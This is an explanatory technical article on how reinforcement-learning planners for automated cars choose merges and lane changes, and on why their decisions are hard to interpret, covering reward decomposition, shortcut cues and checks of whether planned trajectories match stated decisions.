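# Interpretability and reliability of reinforcement-learning planners for merging and lane changes

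## How automated cars decide to merge, and how reinforcement learning trains them

A behaviour planner is the part of an automated car that chooses a manoeuvre, such as merging, waiting, yielding or changing lane. Engineers can write its rules by hand or train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the car observes to an action. In most recent planners the policy is a neural network with thousands of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the car pulled in ahead of one driver and waited for the next.

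That makes a planner's interpretability and reliability hard to establish. Interpretability is how well a person can find out what produced a decision. Reliability is how consistently the planner chooses acceptable manoeuvres, including in traffic unlike its training. Lane changes and on-ramp merges are good for studying both because the choices are few and easy to name, while other drivers' reactions are hard to predict.

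### One merge from start to finish

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) simulated a merge in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*. Ten to fourteen cars, each 4 metres long, drive along 150 metres of main lane at about 5 metres per second, with some gaps of under 2 metres between them. The ego vehicle (the automated car that the planner controls) comes up the ramp without priority. If it does not fit into any gap, it can enter only when a car on the main lane slows down to make room.

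In the example run that Bouton and colleagues describe, the ego vehicle slows as it nears the traffic. At 13 seconds, it has found a cooperative driver and begins to edge in. At 18 seconds, it is in the main lane, following the car in front.

An automated car can fail at merging by causing a collision or by stopping on the ramp and staying there. Roboticists call the second failure the freezing robot problem. A planner that assumes other cars never react to it will find no safe gap in dense traffic, so it never moves. On many ramps, the car also can't wait indefinitely because the lane ends. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical layout with two main lanes and a blocked ramp lane that the automated car must leave before it reaches the obstruction. Driving slowly is safer there,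 but it reduces the ramp's capacity.

Bouton and colleagues used a simple rule to decide when a simulated driver yields. Each driver has a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1, and makes room if the ego vehicle's time to the merge point is less than *c* times the driver's own. A driver with *c* = 0.5 who is 8 seconds from the merge point will therefore yield only to a car that would get there in under 4 seconds, and a driver with *c* = 0 ignores the ego vehicle until that vehicle crosses the merge point. The policy learns about cooperation only from drivers that follow this rule, and Bouton and colleagues grant that real people may not drive quite like this.

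The behaviour planner does only part of this work. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) describes the usual architecture, in which perception software turns sensor readings into a picture of the surrounding traffic, planning software decides what to do, and control software works the steering and pedals. Planning has two layers. The behaviour planner makes a decision, such as "merge behind the blue car", and a motion planner turns it into a trajectory, the sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. The learned part can be narrow. In the highway planner from *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alizadeh, Moghadam and colleagues, 2019), the network chooses only whether to keep the lane, go left or go right. A conventional steering controller then aims the car at one point 5 metres ahead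 and another up to 100 metres ahead, and a standard car-following formula sets the speed.

### The merge as a mathematical problem

To apply reinforcement learning, engineers must model the merge as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In a merge, the state is the position and speed of every nearby car. An action might be to brake slightly harder. The transition function covers everything the traffic could do in the next half second, including how other drivers respond to that braking. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

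No car can observe the whole state, though, because part of it is in other drivers' minds. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides the drivers on the main lane into cooperative ones, who try to open a gap, and distracted ones, who do not react, and the ego vehicle cannot tell which is which. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, and the unobserved variable a latent state. The planner can account for this by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each possibility. In Bouton and colleagues' version, the software predicts each nearby driver's next position and speed twice, once as a fully cooperative driver and once as a wholly uncooperative one. It compares both predictions with what the driver then did and updates the belief using Bayes' rule. If the observed braking was four times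 as likely from a cooperative driver, a belief of 0.5 that the driver is cooperative rises to 0.8.

The quantity that training maximises is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Bouton and colleagues used a very simple reward. The policy gets +1 for reaching a point 50 metres past the merge, −1 for a collision and nothing otherwise. The reward has no term for time, but the discount factor favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.95 and a time step of half a second, reaching the goal in 10 seconds is worth about 0.36 at the outset, and reaching it in 15 seconds is worth about 0.21.

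Those numbers also imply a trade-off between delay and crash risk that nobody wrote down, and finding it takes some arithmetic even though the reward is short and readable. Suppose that merging now would bring the car to its goal in 10 seconds but might cause a crash after 4, while waiting would bring it there safely in 15. A policy that maximised this return exactly would merge now whenever the chance of a crash was below about 14 per cent. No engineer would pick that figure for a road car, and Bouton and colleagues write that their policies would need a separate safety mechanism before deployment.

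To choose between actions, a planner needs to know what each one is worth. The Q-value, written *Q(s, a)*, is the return that the policy can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of merging now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next time step, averaged over the ways the traffic might move. A planner with exact Q-values would only have to choose the action with the highest Q-value. When part of the state is hidden, the planner uses the observation or the belief in place of *s*.

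### Deep Q-learning and policy gradients

Early programs kept Q-values in a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so for driving the table would be impossibly large, and deep Q-learning replaces it with a neural network that takes in the observation and puts out one Q-value per action. The network starts with arbitrary values. Training then uses the Bellman equation as a correction rule. After each step in the simulator, the algorithm computes a target from the reward *r* and the next state *s′*,

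$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and nudges the network's estimate towards it. Say the car brakes a little, no reward arrives, and the network rates the best next action at 0.40. The target for braking is then 0.38. If the network had rated braking at 0.30, the update raises it. Over millions of such steps the +1 at the goal works its way back to the choices made far up the ramp. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain two devices that keep the process stable. The algorithm stores past steps and learns from random samples of them, since consecutive moments in traffic are too alike, and it computes the targets with an older copy of the network that it refreshes only now and then.

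The networks can be small. Bouton and colleagues used one with fifteen inputs, two layers of 64 and 32 units, and seven actions, which comes to roughly 3,300 adjustable parameters. They trained one policy on three million steps in about 40 minutes.

When Bouton and colleagues first began training in dense traffic, the policy learned to stand still in the ramp lane, where it avoided every collision but never merged. Attempts to merge mostly earned the −1, and the policy rarely encountered the cooperation it needed to earn the +1. The researchers fixed this by starting with as few as five cars on the main lane and raising the density later, a technique called curriculum learning. They could also have added a reward for moving forward, but judged that it would take too much tuning.

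Policy-gradient methods leave out the table of values and train the policy directly. Here the network gives a probability for each action, and after each trial the algorithm raises the probability of the actions that preceded a high return:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α for the size of the step and π for the policy. Returns are noisy, since a bad choice on the ramp can end well when another driver happens to brake. Actor-critic methods therefore add a second network, the critic, which estimates the return to expect in each state. The policy then learns from the advantage, the amount by which an action turned out better than the critic's estimate.

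Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the best-known method of this family in driving research. Its addition is a limit on how much the policy can change from one batch of experience. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and Â is the estimated advantage, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

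with ε usually 0.1 or 0.2. Take a policy that merged with probability 0.20 in some situation, and merging turned out well. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability to 0.24 improves the score and raising it further adds nothing, so one lucky merge cannot turn a cautious policy into a reckless one. Martínez Gómez, García Daza and Sotelo Vázquez (2023), in *Temporal Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crowded Lane Merging Maneuvers*, trained a merging planner with PPO and included information about past moments in its observation to make it steadier.

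The choice of algorithm affects what an engineer can inspect afterwards. Deep Q-learning gives a value for every action, so an engineer can see, for example, that "wait" scored only slightly higher than "merge". PPO gives a set of probabilities and, from the critic, a single value for the whole situation. Neither algorithm's outputs show which of the surrounding cars decided the outcome. There is usually no traffic forecast to inspect either. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA and found that more than 80 per cent rely on model-free methods, which learn values or actions without building an explicit model of how the traffic will move.

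### What published planners observe, choose and optimise

Most merging and lane-change planners take a short list of numbers as input. Alizadeh and colleagues' network receives 27: the ego vehicle's speed, two flags for whether there is a lane on the left and on the right, and the relative position, relative speed and lane of each of eight other cars. Bouton and colleagues used the ego vehicle's motion and four neighbours, each with a position, a speed and a current estimate of whether that driver will yield. In *Z-Merge* (2025), a roadside unit also sends the car information it cannot sense for itself, including the average speed and density of traffic before, in and beside the merging zone, and the length of the queues.

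Other designs replace the list with a grid of occupied spaces, a camera image or a laser scan. Some use a graph, in which vehicles are nodes and the relations between them are links, which handles a changing number of cars better. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) caution that richer input does not automatically give a better policy, since the network must first learn to extract the relevant information. They add that many planners with raw sensor input still need the plain positions and speeds. The short list also makes the planner easier to understand, because each number on it already has a name.

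The simplest planners choose from a handful of manoeuvres. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that deep Q-learning suits the choice between staying in lane, changing left and changing right. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses five actions, which an ordinary controller carries out: turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up and slow down. Planners for junctions sometimes choose among wait, pass and yield. Li and colleagues consider such actions easy to interpret but coarse, and liable to make the car jerk when it switches between them. Many recent planners output steering and acceleration directly, which gives finer control but is harder to train. Other planners fall between these two approaches. They pick one trajectory from a fixed set, or choose a target point and a speed and leave the path to other software.

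Bouton and colleagues' planner belongs to none of these groups. Every half second it changes the acceleration by up to 1 metre per second squared in either direction, keeps it unchanged, brakes hard or releases the brake. No output of the network corresponds to "merge ahead of the green car", a description that a person adds after watching what the car did in simulation.

Rewards are more varied than either, and usually longer than Bouton and colleagues' two terms. Li and colleagues find that most planners add up weighted terms for safety, efficiency, comfort and obeying traffic rules, along with completing the task. Alizadeh and colleagues publish their full list:

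| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +50 |
| Collision | −50 |
| Trying to leave the road | −20 |
| Less than 1.8 seconds from a collision at current speeds | −5 |
| Each lane change | −1 |
| Speed | the gain over the starting speed, as a fraction of the maximum |

On this scale, one collision is penalised as much as fifty lane changes or ten near misses. The multi-agent planner of 2021 adds a ramp penalty of $-\exp(-(x-L)^2/10L)$, where *x* is the distance the car has covered on a ramp of length *L*. On a 100-metre ramp, the penalty is 0.08 at the halfway mark, 0.67 at 80 metres and 1 at the end, so the pressure to merge rises mostly in the second half of the ramp. *Z-Merge* maps every term to a common range before weighting it, to keep any one term from dominating.

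Designers choose the reward weights largely by trial and error. Zhu and Zhao concluded in 2021 that these reward designs lack theoretical support and that changing them can produce a substantially different driving policy. Li and colleagues give an example in which a designer adds a small reward for staying near the middle of the lane, to speed up learning. Combined with the safety terms, this reward teaches the car to trail a slow vehicle indefinitely. Such effects bear directly on reliability. They also limit interpretability, because a person can read every term of a reward and still fail to predict the policy it produces.

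In most studies, only the ego vehicle learns, and the other vehicles are treated as part of the environment. Multi-agent planners train several automated cars together, commonly with shared information during training and only local observations on the road. *Z-Merge* and the 2021 planner both work this way, because a merge goes better if the cars on the main lane also learn to make room. However, the number of joint situations grows quickly with each added car, and one car's choice may make sense only given what the others have learned.

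Nearly all this training takes place in simulators. *Reinforcement Learning for Lane-Changing Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists SUMO, CARLA and SMARTS as the major ones. CARLA renders streets in three dimensions and supplies simulated camera and laser data. SUMO simulates traffic and suits work with many vehicles at once and planners that need only positions and speeds. Bouton and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues wrote their own simulators, in which formulas determine how the other drivers behave.

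### What counts as an interpretable planner

Tian and colleagues rated planners of this kind on safety, driving efficiency, training efficiency, unselfishness towards other drivers, and interpretability. Of 16 studies of ramps, 9 addressed interpretability, the highest share for any road type. Across highways, ramps, roundabouts and junctions, 39.5 per cent of studies addressed interpretability, compared with 58 per cent for safety and 77.8 per cent for driving efficiency.

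Even that overstates how interpretable the planners are. All nine ramp studies were counted as interpretable because their designers combined the learned component with a familiar one: a car-following formula, a conventional controller, a map of risk around other vehicles, a set of safety rules, or a game-theoretic model. But a formula that governs the following distance can be easy to understand even if the network that decides when to merge is not. Two of the nine were counted because of ramp metering, which regulates the flow of cars onto the highway and is not a behaviour planner. For roundabouts, Tian and colleagues counted one study as interpretable because its training moved from sparse to dense traffic, as a human learner might. Bouton and colleagues trained their network the same way to stop their car from freezing, and it did not make the network easier to interpret.

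The other surveys cover interpretability less. Li and colleagues omit it for lack of space, except in their remarks on actions, and the 2026 lane-change survey calls for future work on explainable mechanisms. So it helps to separate three ideas that the literature often conflates.

A planner is interpretable by design if a person can read its working parts directly. Examples include small decision trees and MOBIL, the hand-written lane-change rule against which Alizadeh and colleagues tested their network. MOBIL permits a lane change if the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, and if the weighted gain in acceleration for the drivers concerned exceeds a small threshold. When the rule blocks a lane change, an engineer can see which condition failed. In their simulations, however, MOBIL was sensitive to measurement noise and the trained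 network less so, which suggests why engineers do not simply stay with such rules.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a network after training. It may be a picture showing which inputs seem to have affected the network's output, or a simpler model that imitates the network closely enough to substitute for it.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real cause of the behaviour. Suppose a car waits on the ramp and its screen displays "waiting for the blue car to pass". If the planner had learned to slow down at that point on the ramp and would have waited even on an empty road, the message is plausible but false. One way to check is to delete the blue car from the input and see whether the planner still waits.

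How faithful an explanation must be depends on who uses it. Engineers need a faithful explanation to repair a planner, for instance one that cuts in because the drivers in its simulator always braked. Crash investigators need one too, because they must account for a single event and may have to assign blame. A passenger mostly wants to know, within a second or two, whether the car has detected the lorry, though false reassurance is worse than none. Regulators must judge a planner before it has encountered most of the situations it will face, and even a faithful explanation of one merge covers only that merge.

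## Why a trained merging policy does not show its reasons

The network that Bouton and colleagues trained is small enough that an engineer could follow the arithmetic from the other cars' positions and speeds to the chosen acceleration, but would still not learn why the car merged. Each of the 64 units in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, so it mixes the ego vehicle's speed with the positions of four other cars. The 32 units in the second layer then combine the outputs of the first. The training does not require any single unit to represent the size of a gap or the risk of a crash.

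Scale is a weak explanation for the opacity of a network with about 3,300 parameters. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the opacity of reinforcement-learning systems to scale, arguing that nobody can track every parameter and build up an account of the whole network, so nobody knows which features it uses. Stronger explanations concern what the parameters come to reflect through training: a single score for several aims, guesses about other drivers, rewards that arrive much later, cues that happened to work, and the habits of simulated traffic.

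### One score for several aims

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The car may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and the Q-value doesn't show which, because it adds both considerations into one number.

The same thing happens in a merge. Suppose a planner's reward adds up a term for speed, a term for comfort and a penalty of 10 for a crash. On two occasions the car comes alongside a gap, and the expected future rewards are these:

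| Action | Speed | Comfort | Crash | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge into gap A | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.82 |
| Merge into gap B | 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.82 |
| Wait (either time) | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.74 |

Merging scores 0.82 in both cases, which is 0.90 minus 0.08 for risk in A and 1.00 minus 0.18 in B. Waiting scores less, so the car merges both times. Ignoring discounting, the crash column implies a collision in 0.8 per cent of merges like A and 1.8 per cent of merges like B. An ordinary Q-network outputs only the total score in the last column, so an engineer who sees 0.82 twice cannot tell that the planner accepted more than double the risk in B to gain speed.

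This also affects reliability. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy that maximises a weighted sum does not necessarily maximise the safety part of it. The paper's merging planner therefore counts safety violations as a separate cost, and is trained to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. The limit lies between 0 and 0.1 and depends on the user's risk tolerance and the traffic density. Anyone can read it before the car sets off, which is an advantage. However, the cost is also a sum. It combines collisions, unexpected decisions and risky behaviour, which includes being on course to run out of ramp, so a likely crash and a likely failure to merge still count towards the same number.

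### What reward decomposition recovers

The most direct reply is to stop adding the terms together so early. Reward decomposition trains the network to put out one Q-value for each reward term *c*, and the planner adds them up only to choose an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

After each step in the simulator, the algorithm finds the next action with the highest total, *a⁺*, and moves every part towards its own target:

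$$y_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when the values are stored in a table, each part converges to its correct value for the best policy. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but in a small grid world where they could compute the true values, the network's parts came very close to them.

In the merging example, this method would give the engineer the whole table. The 2019 paper *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* draws such values as "reward bars", one for each term under each action, and presents them as a visual explanation of the choice. Subtracting the bars for waiting from the bars for merging shows how much each term counted for or against merging. For gap A, the differences are +0.20 for speed, −0.05 for comfort and −0.07 for crashes. For gap B, they are +0.35, −0.10 and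 −0.17.

Some rewards have ten or more terms, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also shorten the explanation. They keep the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, and then the fewest disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. In the example, this drops comfort and leaves "speed, despite the crash risk" for both gaps. The shortened version is correct, but without the sizes of the bars it no longer shows the difference between the gaps that the decomposition revealed.

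The parts can also mislead if the training rule is wrong. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture, calculates each part as if the agent's next action will be the one that is best for that part. In a merge, the speed part would be based on the car accelerating into the lane and the crash part on it braking and staying on the ramp, which cannot both happen. When Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent this way in the grid world, it stopped directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the gold part still included gold that the agent might collect later.

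The best-known highway example uses that older rule. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars on a multi-lane road, with bars for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. They present the bars as a faithful picture of the decision. This is true of the choice itself, because the car adds up those numbers to pick an action, but the numbers need not match the rewards it later collects. The penalty of −3 for a crash had no bar of its own, so a display like this could not separate gap A from gap B.

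People did learn something about the cars' preferences from the bars. Septon and colleagues asked 127 participants which of two rewards each car favoured, or whether it was indifferent. In a close case, where speeding up earned 8 points and changing lanes 5, participants who saw bars answered correctly 44 to 55 per cent of the time, depending on the scenes shown. Those who watched only videos were correct 18 to 26 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing among three answers.

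Decomposition may be more useful to engineers than to passengers. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied it to a rocket-landing game and found that the bonuses added to speed up learning controlled nearly every decision, while the penalty for crashing had little effect. Engineers could run the same check on a merging planner whose penalty grows along the ramp, to see whether the car merged because the gap was good or because the penalty was rising. The researchers also found large positive values for terms that could only be negative, and traced them to a fault in the optimisation. That error would have been very hard to notice in a single combined Q-value.

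All of this depends on a reward whose terms add up and mean what their names suggest. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines a reward term called "comfort car following" as a score for time to collision plus a score for following distance, minus the square of the jerk. A bar labelled "comfort" would therefore reflect a good deal of crash risk. The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) is mostly progress multiplied by six factors for such things as speed, comfort and time to collision. If two factors are 0.5 and the rest are 1, the car keeps a quarter of its progress reward. Raising either factor alone to 1 would regain 0.25 of the progress reward and raising both would regain 0.75, so there is no natural way to divide the loss between them.

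In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extend the method to a broad class of actor-critic planners. But in these planners a separate policy network picks the action, so the bars show the critic's estimates and reflect the choice only indirectly.

Even if the bars were perfectly accurate, the −0.18 for gap B would not show which car poses the danger or whether the collision would come in one second or eight. The value is also only an estimate and may be wrong.

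### Other drivers and later rewards

Much of that −0.18 depends on whether the driver behind the gap will brake. *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space* (2018) plots the four parts of its reward separately during training, and the part for distance to the car behind never settles, partly because that car's driver also controls the distance.

A network may learn to estimate drivers' intentions even when its inputs do not include them. Bouton and colleagues suspect that theirs did. Their basic policy received 12 numbers about the motion of the ego vehicle and its neighbours but nothing about cooperation, and it crashed in 2 per cent of 1,000 simulated merges. Policies that also received each driver's cooperation level, or a running estimate of it, crashed in about 0.6 per cent. The researchers also tested a planner that simulates possible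 futures before every move. It had no collisions when it was given the true cooperation levels, but its collision rate was far more than 1 per cent when it had to assume them. The network's collision rate rose much less without this information, so its hidden layers may have been estimating some of it.

The researchers inferred from crash rates that the policy might estimate other drivers' character, and they offer this only as a possible explanation. A policy that edges forward and continues whenever the gap widens would also cope fairly well, without estimating anyone's character. If the estimate exists, it has no label and could be spread over many units. The policy was safer when it was given an explicit estimate, and engineers could read that number. The learned models of driver intention discussed later are appealing for the same reasons. However, it is still just as unclear how the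 network uses the number.

The delay between an action and its reward also obscures the reason for the action. In the same simulator, the car receives its only positive reward about 10 seconds, or 20 decisions, after it enters the lane. The reward it receives while edging in therefore does not explain why it is doing so. The action is based on a forecast of future rewards, and the network outputs only their total.

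A Q-value can also be split by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) trains a network to predict the expected reward at each future step, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) shows how to split by step and by reward term together, as long as the terms combine linearly. The −0.18 for gap B might split into −0.15 in the first two seconds and −0.03 afterwards, which would suggest that the car behind is the cause. The opposite pattern would suggest a queue further along the road. However, twenty steps, three terms and five actions make 300 numbers for a single decision, and knowing when a crash is likely does not explain what would cause it.

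### Cues and habits from the training traffic

A policy can choose good actions for a bad reason. The standard example is the video game Pong, in which the computer's paddle is programmed to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that trained players could position themselves by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes one such player that reached the maximum score, so neither its results nor its moves revealed that it relied on the opponent's paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent or stopped it moving, performance fell. Agents with symbolic rules had the same weakness, so readable rules do not prevent the problem, although they should make it easier to spot.

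A merging policy can learn similar shortcuts. If dense traffic in the simulator is always slow, the policy could use the speed of the main lane as a stand-in for the size of the gaps. It would do well in training, but it would wait for no reason on a slow, nearly empty road and cut in too readily when dense traffic moves fast. The crash bar would not show this. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out more generally that reward decomposition does not show which aspects of the situation drive each Q-value. They therefore train a filter for each reward term to pass on only as much of the input as is needed to predict that term.

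In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) built a policy with this kind of fault in a toy traffic world. They scrambled the traffic-light input during training, so the policy had to copy the car in front. It drove correctly while that car obeyed the light, but ran the red light when the other car did. Removing the car in front from the input would not fix the fault, because the policy needs that information to avoid a collision when the light is green. Since the researchers forced the fault, their experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces one. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) comes closer to showing this, though it does not study driving. Its agent learned to answer factual questions by searching the web, and those questions always carried a certain text marker. When the researchers added the marker to a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web instead of running code.

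A policy trained by reinforcement learning may still rely on a feature only because the environment always pairs it with the outcome. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore finds a serious objection to this line of argument incomplete. The objection is that a reinforcement learner acts and sees the consequences, so it should learn causes where a system trained on recordings would learn only associations. A merging policy can learn what braking does by trying it, but it cannot slow the whole main lane while leaving the gaps wide, so it cannot test whether speed or spacing mattered. How far driving policies rely on such cues has to be measured, as discussed later.

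The Q-values also reflect only the reactions of the simulated drivers. In Bouton and colleagues' simulator, cooperation levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so half of all drivers yield when they are 8 seconds from the merge point and the ego vehicle is 4 seconds away. On a road where no driver's level exceeded 0.5, none would yield in that situation, yet the Q-value for merging, including the part that comes from crashes, would be the same as in the simulator.

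Anyone can find this assumption in the simulator's code, but the code does not show which of its consequences the policy came to depend on. The simulated drivers predict the ego vehicle's arrival from its current speed. If the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the merge point and speeds up from 5 to 8 metres per second, its predicted arrival drops from 4 seconds to 2.5, and a driver with a cooperation level of 0.4 who is 8 seconds away switches from ignoring it to yielding. A policy could learn to produce such bursts of speed because they work on this formula, even though nobody programmed the tactic and a human driver might respond quite differently.

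### The case for plotting a small policy

Many merging policies take about a dozen numbers and choose among three to five actions. For these, an engineer might find this discussion excessive, because a chart can show what the policy does without anyone extracting reasons from the weights. With the 12-input policy, the engineer can fix ten inputs at typical values and vary the distance and speed of the car behind over 50 values each. Running the network on all 2,500 combinations takes a moment, and colouring each point by the chosen action shows where "speed up" changes to "brake". The chart is faithful because each point is the policy's own output.

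*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) includes a heat map of the learned value at different positions of a simulated car. In a lane-change scene, the values were extremely low around a vehicle merging into the middle lane, which fits how the car avoided it.

Charts also help with some of the problems raised earlier. Varying speed and gap size separately would show whether the policy uses one as a stand-in for the other. A separate chart for each reward term would show which term determines the decision. The practical engineer is largely right about ramps with one or two other cars nearby, where a policy gets called a black box mostly because nobody has drawn the charts.

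Mapping a policy's output for every combination of inputs becomes impractical as vehicles are added. At ten values per input, a complete map of a 12-input policy has 10¹² points, which would take about 12 days to compute at a million points a second. One more neighbour adds a position and a speed, which multiplies the time by 100, to about three years. A second extra neighbour raises it to more than 300 years. The planner of Li, Yuan and colleagues uses five numbers for each observed vehicle, one of them a flag for whether the vehicle is visible, so each additional car multiplies the number of points by at least 10,000. Some newer training schemes also vary the reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) draws the weight on collisions at random between 0 and 3. If a network receives such weights as inputs, each one adds another dimension to the map.

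Most points on these maps are irrelevant because they represent overlapping cars or traffic that never occurs. Engineers can make the task manageable again by restricting themselves to situations from simulated or recorded driving, but then they see only the situations somebody thought to include. Viewing the points is also harder than computing them. A flat chart can show only two inputs at a time, so covering every pair takes 66 charts for 12 inputs and 300 for the 25 inputs of Septon and colleagues' highway cars. Each chart holds for only one setting of all the other inputs. The policy may accept a gap when the car ahead is cruising but refuse it when that car brakes, and its decision may change again if there is a lorry in the next lane.

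Automated searches for misleading cues also become harder as the number of inputs grows. Gajcin and Dusparic's method compares a policy with others that use different subsets of its inputs, and each added input doubles the number of subsets. Their traffic environment had six inputs and therefore 64 subsets, of which they tried three. Twelve inputs would give 4,096 subsets, and 25 would give more than 33 million.

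## Interpretable decisions and interpretable trajectories

To explain why a car merged, an engineer must first choose which output to explain. The planner may output a decision, such as "merge behind the blue car". The planner, or software downstream of it, then plans a trajectory for the next few seconds. The car's actual motion can differ from both the decision and the trajectory. Some researchers call a planner interpretable because people can read its decisions, and others because people can see its trajectories. These two properties allow different checks.

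### One merge into a 30-metre gap

Suppose that traffic on the main lane moves at 10 metres per second, with 30 metres of free road between a blue car and the green car behind it. The ego vehicle is 5 metres long and drives alongside the gap at the same speed. Its planner decides to merge behind the blue car, which leaves 25 metres to divide between the two neighbours:

| Where the ego vehicle ends up | Space to the blue car | Space to the green car | Time gap for the green driver |
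|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind the blue car | 5 m | 20 m | 2.0 s |
| In the middle | 12.5 m | 12.5 m | 1.25 s |
| Just ahead of the green car | 20 m | 5 m | 0.5 s |

All of these trajectories carry out the same decision. Ending up just ahead of the green car would probably make its driver brake hard, and an engineer who checked only the decision would miss that.

The trajectory doesn't show the reason either. If the car heads for the middle of the gap, the policy may have estimated that the gap was long enough or predicted that the green driver would yield, or the car may have reached a stretch of ramp where the penalty for staying was rising. The planned positions and speeds could be identical in all three cases. The reason would matter in some later merge, because a policy that responds mainly to the ramp penalty might also force the car into a 15-metre gap.

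The car's motion can depart from both the decision and the planned trajectory because planners keep replanning. A trajectory may cover three seconds, but the car follows it only until the next plan arrives, perhaps half a second later. If the green driver speeds up in the meantime, the planner may switch to waiting, and the car never enters the gap. The motion then contradicts the original decision, even though the decision and the plan matched at every step.

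### A function that reads decisions from trajectories

Checking whether a trajectory matches a decision requires a rule for translating one into the other. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, define a function Φ that takes any trajectory and returns the decision it amounts to. They built it for a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. Their Φ compares the current speed $v_0$ with $v_{\text{end}}$, the average speed over the last half second of a three-second trajectory *a*:

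$$\Phi(a)=\begin{cases}\text{stop} & \text{if } v_{\text{end}} < 0.5 \text{ m/s}\\ \text{slow down} & \text{if } v_{\text{end}}-v_0 < -1 \text{ m/s}\\ \text{speed up} & \text{if } v_{\text{end}}-v_0 > 1 \text{ m/s}\\ \text{keep speed} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule works from top to bottom, so a plan that ends at a standstill counts as "stop" even though it also slows the car. The say-do gap is then the share of moments at which the planned trajectory contradicts the stated decision, and the say-exec gap is the same share for the motion that the car actually drives:

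$$\text{say-do}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Phi(a_t)\neq d_t],\qquad \text{say-exec}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Phi(e_t)\neq d_t]$$

Here $d_t$ is the decision stated at moment *t*, $a_t$ the trajectory planned at that moment and $e_t$ the motion that follows. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a planner states "slow down" at 100 moments and four of the trajectories it plans at those moments hold the speed steady, its say-do gap is 4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report 1.8 and 52.4 per cent for the two gaps in their own planner, and attribute the difference to replanning.

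Both numbers depend on the choice of Φ. With these thresholds, a plan that takes the car from 10 to 9.1 metres per second counts as "keep speed", and one that takes it to 8.9 counts as "slow down". More seriously for merging, this Φ ignores sideways movement, so a steady-speed merge and a steady-speed drive along the ramp both count as "keep speed".

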